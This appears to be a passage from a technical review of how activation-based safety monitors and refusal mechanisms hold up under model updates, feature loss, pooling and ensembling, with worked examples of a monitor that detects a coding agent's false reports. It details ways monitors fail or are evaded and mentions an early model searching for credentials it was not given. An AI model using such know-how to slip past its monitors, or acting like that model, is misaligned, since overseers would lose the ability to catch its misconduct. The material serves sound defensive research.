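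An intervention gives firmer evidence that suppression itself lowers the features. When Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and multiplied the suppressing features' strengths by eight, the target feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. When they amplified random active features in the same layers by the same factor, the target's activation fell by 6% and 5% of refusals changed. The extra compliance may not come from the target feature alone, because the amplified features also affect everything else they connect to.

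Removing a single feature stopped as many as 82.5% of refusals, but restoring a single feature on the reworded requests rarely brought refusal back. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal is distributed over several features, but this doesn't make those features redundant. If removing any one feature breaks a behaviour and restoring any one fails to repair it, the model seems to need the features together, and each additional feature is another way for the behaviour to fail. The effect was smaller in Qwen3 8B, where removing the most important feature stopped 53.8% of refusals, so its features may be partly redundant.

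### Updates to the model

Developers keep changing a model after building a monitor for it, and one update can alter every feature the monitor reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights.

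| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

The damage from fine-tuning extended across most of the layers Duan tested, so a backup probe at another layer may fail in the same update. The damage also depended on the concept being probed. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

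In 42 cases, Duan also trained a new probe on the updated model. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly survived, but the old probes were using the wrong direction to detect it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 256 refusal examples lowered the old probes' performance by 8.1 points, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop. That experiment used the same test prompts as Duan's most stable monitor, so a monitor that is stable under one developer's fine-tuning may not be stable under another's.

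How much a probe's direction changes depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for test recognition across versions of OLMo. The probe directions were almost identical among the post-trained versions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The similarity between the base model and those versions was lower, at 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the correct direction keeps 72% of the separation between the classes, which would lower an AUROC of 0.943 to about 0.87.

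A model update can also break a monitor while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, made 18 before-and-after comparisons covering 16 updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the updated model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

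| Update | AUROC | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | Down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% |

The operator of the v0.2 monitor would see fewer false alarms and a nearly perfect ranking, even though the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

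Most of the failures came from turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Nine later comparisons were mostly between models that were already instruction-tuned, and only three of the nine crossed the limits. The two sets also differed in how the models received their prompts, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the gap to the type of update.

Duan's much larger drops in AUROC may come from which tokens and layers the probes read. Duan used the last token of the prompt and averaged results over six layers and four concepts, whereas Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens and used the layer where the probe had worked best. Neither study tested this explanation.

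Extra features may not help when an update shifts and stretches all the scores together, as each update in Shire and Kim's study largely did. In 57 of 63 cases, they could account for the change in a threshold's false alarm rate, to within a factor of 1.5, using only the new mean and spread of the benign scores.

A linear probe adds up its features, so it also adds up any shift they share. The earlier monitor has twenty independent features and a threshold of 10.4. If an update moves each feature by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.45. If it moves every feature by 0.1 in the same direction, the total moves by 2. An upward shift of 2 raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, and a downward shift of 2 lowers recall from 46% to 30%.

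Safety training may disrupt a safety monitor more than ordinary fine-tuning does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on general instructions, the monitor's false alarm rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. After 25 steps on a safety dataset instead, it reached 21 times the target at the worst layer.

Further training can also change a feature's effect on the model. Anthropic trained an SAE on one post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and used its features to monitor reinforcement learning. The pipeline flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. The system card reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular features.

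A feature's effect could vary even within one version of the model. In one case, an early version searched for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less, often because it refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made the misbehaviour more common, and a larger increase made it rarer.

This means a developer can't assume that an intervention tested on one snapshot will work on the next. The monitor may still be as accurate, since a feature can keep predicting a behaviour after its causal role changes. The system card doesn't report whether related features changed together, which would determine how much protection a group of them offers.

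Redundant features don't help when the model lacks the concept being monitored. Haralambiev (2026) found in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes can miss a model that doesn't represent its harmful conduct as wrong. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that optimising a model against its monitor can also defeat a fixed probe.

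### When spare features help

Redundancy protects a monitor only if the spare features fail for different reasons than the others. The most direct check is to count how often two signals miss the same cases. Doda's results allow this count for the last-token probe and the method that follows the whole sequence. Each model received 900 wrapped requests, and the final column shows the overlap expected by chance, which is the product of the two miss rates.

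| Model | Last-token probe misses | Sequence method misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 17 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 118 | 27 | 12 | 3.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 328 | 27 | 18 | 9.8 |

The two methods miss the same requests about two to three times as often as independent methods would. They learned from the same plain prompts, and some requests may be harder for both. The sequence method is still a valuable backup for the probe, since it reduces OLMo's misses from 328 to 18. The probe adds little to the sequence method on Llama, where it catches only three of the 17 requests that the sequence method misses. In all three models, multiplying the miss rates would have made the combination look safer than it is.

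The probe must also give the spare features some weight before any feature fails. A lasso penalty can remove that weight, as can training data in which the main cue is always present. The threshold must also suit the scores the probe produces after a failure.

Suppose ten of the monitor's twenty features depend on the wording of the agent's final message and the other ten on its earlier tool calls. A new message template sets all ten wording features to zero and leaves the tool-call features unchanged. Before the change, the monitor caught 46% of false reports at a 1% false-alarm rate.

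| Features with weight in the probe | Threshold | AUROC after the change | Recall after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Old | 0.50 | 0% |
| Wording and tool calls | Old | 0.868 | 4% |
| Wording and tool calls | Reset to 1% false alarms | 0.868 | 23% |

A probe that reads only the wording gives every report the same score, so changing its threshold cannot help. The probe that reads both groups keeps most of its ranking but needs a new threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10.4 to 7.4 raises recall from 4% to 23%, the highest recall the ten surviving features allow at that false alarm rate.

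## Building and testing a monitor that relies on many features

A developer who wants a monitor to rely on tool-call features when wording features fail has to choose the probe's inputs, how training distributes the probe's weight across features, and how to combine scores from different tokens, layers and classifiers. Some of these choices add new evidence, while others only duplicate evidence the monitor already has.

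### Raw activations or SAE features

Tatsat and Shater trained tool-use probes on both kinds of input.

| Accuracy | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SAE | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, held-out steps | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Tool risk, held-out steps | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool need, second benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Tool risk, second benchmark | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

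On the held-out GPT-OSS steps, the raw probe missed 18% of the cases that needed a tool, compared with 26% for the SAE probe, and raised fewer false alarms. On the second benchmark, the raw probe's lead was less consistent, and neither kind of probe assessed risk well.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods on raw activations. They then picked again with SAE probes added to the list, and scored both choices on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the list slightly lowered the average AUROC. Adding them brought no average gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

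Pooling may explain part of the disagreement with Tillman and Mossing, whose SAE probes beat raw ones. Those SAE probes drew on the whole passage, while the main raw probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their SAE probes the same advantage, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell back to 8.7% once the raw probes could also draw on the whole passage. (These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they rest on few cases.)

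SAE probes also tended to generalise worse to changed inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase. Twenty features that each detect an English phrase would all fail on the same French message.

Auditors can find flaws in training data by inspecting SAE features. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about authorship. The researchers later found the same flaw in a raw probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at its highest scores. SAE features made the flaw easier to find but weren't necessary.

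A sensible design uses a raw probe to flag cases and SAE features to investigate them, so the developer runs the SAE only on flagged cases. The SAE's explanation of a flag can be incomplete, because the raw probe may respond to information that the SAE leaves out.

### Spreading weight with feature dropout

Feature dropout is a way of training a probe to cope with missing features. On each training example, it sets every feature to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the surviving features by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average total unchanged. If training minimises the squared difference between the probe's weighted sum and a target *t*, averaging over the random deletions gives

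loss = (t − Σwᵢzᵢ)² + [p/(1 − p)] Σwᵢ²zᵢ².

The second term is a ridge penalty that penalizes weights on stronger features more. Dropout therefore spreads weight across copies of the same signal, as ridge does, without adding evidence.

Dropping features independently during training doesn't prepare a probe to lose a whole cue. Suppose ten identical wording features and one tool-call feature are all on in every false report, and their contributions must add up to 2. If the wording features together contribute *a* and the tool-call feature contributes *c*, independent dropout penalises a²/10 + c², because the ten copies share the wording contribution. Dropping all ten wording features together changes the penalty to a² + c².

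| What dropout deletes | Wording contribution | Tool-call contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature independently | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| All wording features together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a new message template then switches off the wording features, the first probe keeps 9% of its signal and the second keeps half. Group dropout can lower accuracy on ordinary traffic because it moves the weights away from the best fit to intact data. It also requires the developer to know which features belong together.

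### Pooling over tokens and layers

A monitor of long text must turn thousands of token scores into one decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares ways of doing this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It tests the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with very long prompts, mostly code. The harmless prompts average over 900,000 tokens.

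An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and it can have several heads with different weightings. The table gives error rates on long prompts. Only the third probe's training data included long prompts.

| Pooling method | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
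| Attention probe, highest token score for each head | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average in the best ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging token scores dilutes the signal from a short request in a long prompt. If a 1,000-token request raises the score of each of its tokens by 5, the mean over a 900,000-token prompt rises by less than 0.006. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of that length has a 59% chance of a false alarm.

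The ten-token window is long enough that a single odd token can't easily dominate it, and short enough that the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

Pooling across tokens can find evidence that is missing from the last token, which helps when the signal appears in an unexpected place. But it applies the same probe weights at every token, so a change along the probe's direction can still hide the signal at all of them.

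Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum of each input across tokens, before the probe combines the inputs, improved SAE probes but made raw probes worse. A feature's maximum has a fairly clear meaning, since it is the feature's strongest response anywhere in the text. A single entry in a raw activation vector has no such meaning on its own, and combining the maximum values from different tokens gives a vector that the model never computed.

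Developers can also pool over layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic probe that can join activations from several layers into one long vector. The extra layers may contain information that any one layer lacks, but they also contain many copies of what earlier layers wrote. Duan's tests suggest that the extra layers aren't a reliable backup against a model update.

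Giving a probe features from more layers doesn't ensure that it uses them. Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe for GPT-OSS could use features from six layers, but 13 of its top 20 came from layer 23.

### Combining classifiers

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers. It catches more cases only if its members miss different ones.

Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained harassment, trained a probe on the activations that followed the question, and combined the probe's score with the model's yes-or-no answer. The combination was hardly better than the stronger of the two. Adding the question to SAE probes didn't help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues also couldn't build mixed ensembles of SAE and raw probes that consistently beat ensembles of raw probes alone. In both studies, the combined methods drew on the same model's representation of the same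 text.

Changing the random seed has even less effect. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the best validation result, instead of a typical one, lowered the test error by a median of only 0.003. On the same weighted scale, the simple mean probe's error was 0.064 and the best design's was 0.025. They didn't average across seeds, so the benefit of a seed ensemble could be different.

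Training members on different data can add evidence. In the earlier case, false reports shift a projection one way in bug fixes and the other way in new code. Separate probes for each task can use that direction, even though it is useless to a single linear probe. But if every training set leaves out the same kind of lie, all the members may miss it.

Restricting probes to different subspaces doesn't reliably separate them. Roger's twenty truth probes were orthogonal to one another, yet one edit removed the signal from all of them. Giving one probe only the tokens of the final message and another only the tool-call record separates them better, provided that the later activations aren't simply copies of the earlier ones.

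A classifier outside the monitored model is more likely to fail independently of a probe inside it. Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe with a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges. The two seemed to pick up complementary signals, and the combination was more robust than either alone. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly recommends using a probe alongside the model's output confidence to detect hallucinations, but does not test the combination.

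The rule for combining the classifiers matters as much as their independence. Suppose two independent classifiers each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless traffic.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either classifier flags the case | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both classifiers flag the case | 81% | 0.01% |

A cascade sends a case to the second classifier only if the first one flags it, so the second row applies. This saves compute and reduces false alarms, but the second classifier can't catch attacks that the first one misses. Lowering the first classifier's threshold reduces these misses. If the first classifier then catches 99% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless traffic, the cascade catches 89% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless traffic.

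### Probes in production

Anthropic's system is a cascade of this kind. A linear probe screens every exchange, and suspicious ones go to the combination of probe and fine-tuned model. In training, the developers average the probe's scores over a sliding window, so that a stray high score on one token doesn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic in shadow mode, where the classifiers score exchanges without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier system, and used about a fortieth of the compute needed by a single large classifier. During more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model. This is good evidence that the system resists broad attacks, but the low flag rate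 doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the first probe missed.

Google DeepMind has also deployed misuse probes in Gemini, drawing on the study by Kramár and colleagues, who chose the ten-token-window probe for further experiments. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Probe's errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts, false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
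| Harmless security questions, false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations, false alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks, misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks another model had disguised, misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did as well on short attacks as the model that takes much more compute to run, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks. An average over all the test sets would hide this difference. The results also depend on the threshold. The researchers set it by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and most users are harmless.

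The two classifiers do badly on different kinds of attack, so combining them should help. The researchers trusted the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. An attack with a very low probe score would never reach Flash.

### Training redundancy into the model

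A developer who can retrain the model can try to create spare signals instead of looking for them. Coalson and Hong (2026) do this for refusal in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, aiming for a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after it loses some of the directions that drive refusal.

Their method works in rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, adds it to a list, and removes every listed direction from the activations at all layers and tokens. The model then trains to refuse harmful prompts without them. On harmless prompts, nothing is missing, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. In short,

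loss = −log P(refusal | harmful prompt, all listed directions removed) + λ · KL(original model ‖ new model, on harmless prompts).

The KL term measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1 and ran ten rounds with 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts.

The five trained models had 2 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 28% to 1.6%, averaged over the models and six kinds of attack. The best rival defence reached 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Protection was also uneven, and Llama 3 8B still complied more than 80% of the time in a separate test that gave the attacker some control over the model's output.

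Average accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed, going from 63.4% before training to 62.9% after. The clearer drawback was overcaution. On average, the models complied with 80% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, down from 92%.

With all ten directions removed, the finished Llama 3 8B complied with only 1% of harmful requests. In a control version, each training round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the older ones. Removing the ten directions from that version raised compliance to 97%. This is the closest evidence for group dropout, because training produced real backups only when it removed all the known directions together.

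The researchers also used optimisation to search the finished Llama model for a new refusal direction beyond these ten. Removing the single direction they found raised compliance to 17%. A developer who tested only the directions from training would have missed this weakness. In the other three models tested this way, removing a newly found direction raised compliance to at most 1.5%.

The researchers also removed neurons that mattered on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. In three of four original models, this raised harmful compliance to at least 85% while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than 8%. In the retrained models, raising compliance above 85% reduced accuracy by about 19%. The original Llama 3 8B reached 88% compliance with a 13% loss of accuracy, while the retrained version reached only 78% with a loss of nearly 25%.

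Coalson and Hong take this as a sign of greater redundancy among neurons. It could also mean that training moved refusal onto neurons that ordinary tasks use, in which case removing them would lower accuracy even if refusal were not redundant. Reporting how many neurons had to be removed in each model would help distinguish these explanations.

Even if several directions in a model can produce refusal, they don't necessarily give a monitor redundant inputs. In Llama 3 8B, only the first five of ten directions were clearly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and projections on the other five were close to zero. Attacks also weakened the five active directions together, by 10% to 58%. The model could still refuse, but a monitor that added up those projections would lose some of its signal from each.

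### Testing a twenty-feature monitor

Suppose the developer of the coding agent builds a new monitor with four groups of five features. The groups respond to the wording of the final message, its tone, its description of the tests, and the record of tool calls. The first three groups come from a late layer and the fourth from an early one.

Each feature is 1 higher on average in false reports, with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a correlation of 0.5 within a group and none between groups. The monitor adds up all twenty features. With a threshold of 18.0, it flags 1% of honest reports and catches 60% of false ones. If the noise is normally distributed, removing features has these effects:

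| Features removed | AUROC | Recall, old threshold | Recall, threshold reset to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.966 | 60% | 60% |
| Any one | 0.965 | 55% | 59% |
| One group of five | 0.943 | 33% | 46% |
| Five at random, on average | 0.959 | 31% | 55% |
| The late layer's fifteen | 0.819 | 0% | 15% |
| Fifteen at random, on average | 0.908 | 0% | 33% |

The engineer first removes each feature separately. Recall stays at 55% or higher, which justifies the claim that no single feature is essential on this dataset. With real data, the engineer would also need enough test cases to support the claim. Tatsat and Shater's Gemma test found no flipped decisions in ten steps, but that result would still occur 5% of the time if the true flip rate were 26%.

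The engineer should next look for correlated groups of features, searching the honest reports and the false reports separately, because in a mixed dataset the concept makes every useful feature correlate with the others. At the old threshold, losing a group looks no worse than losing five random features, since both lower the average score by the same amount. After the threshold is reset, recall is 46% without the group and 55% without the random features. The engineer can now claim that the monitor still works, though less well, after losing any one group, provided somebody resets the threshold.

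Removing the late layer removes three groups, and the deployed monitor then catches almost no false reports. Even with a new threshold, it catches 15% of them, less than half of what it catches after losing fifteen random features. The monitor depends on the late layer, although removing any single feature from that layer does little harm.

The engineer then retrains the probe in two ways. First, the engineer trains new weights on the surviving features. This adds less than 2 percentage points in every row of the table, so poor weights aren't the main problem. Second, the engineer removes the late features' directions from that layer's activations and trains a new probe on everything that remains. If this probe catches, say, 50% of the false reports, the activations contain evidence that the monitor doesn't use, and the engineer can build a better monitor. If it fails, the engineer can conclude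 only that this kind of probe doesn't find such evidence.

The whole procedure needs repeating on shifted data, such as reports in another language. Suppose the shift halves the difference between false and honest reports in each of the fifteen late features. Recall falls from 60% to 24%, even though no feature has disappeared. Resetting the threshold doesn't help, because the scores of honest reports haven't changed, and retraining raises recall only to 27%.

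It also now matters which group is lost. Losing any one group left 46% recall after a reset on the original data, but on the shifted data, losing a late group leaves 20% and losing the tool-call group leaves 11%. The engineer's earlier claim that the monitor can survive the loss of any group holds only for data like the original test set.

Each new checkpoint of the agent needs the same tests on freshly recorded activations, starting with recall and false alarms at the existing threshold. Good results on those two measures aren't enough, because the monitor may have come to depend on a single layer. Suppose an update makes the five tool-call features useless but raises the average difference in each late feature from 1 to 1.33. The total difference is still 20 and the noise is the same, so AUROC, recall and the false alarm rate don't change. But when the engineer removes the late layer and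 resets the threshold, recall is 1%, compared with 15% before the update. That equals the false alarm rate, so the monitor does no better than chance without the late layer.
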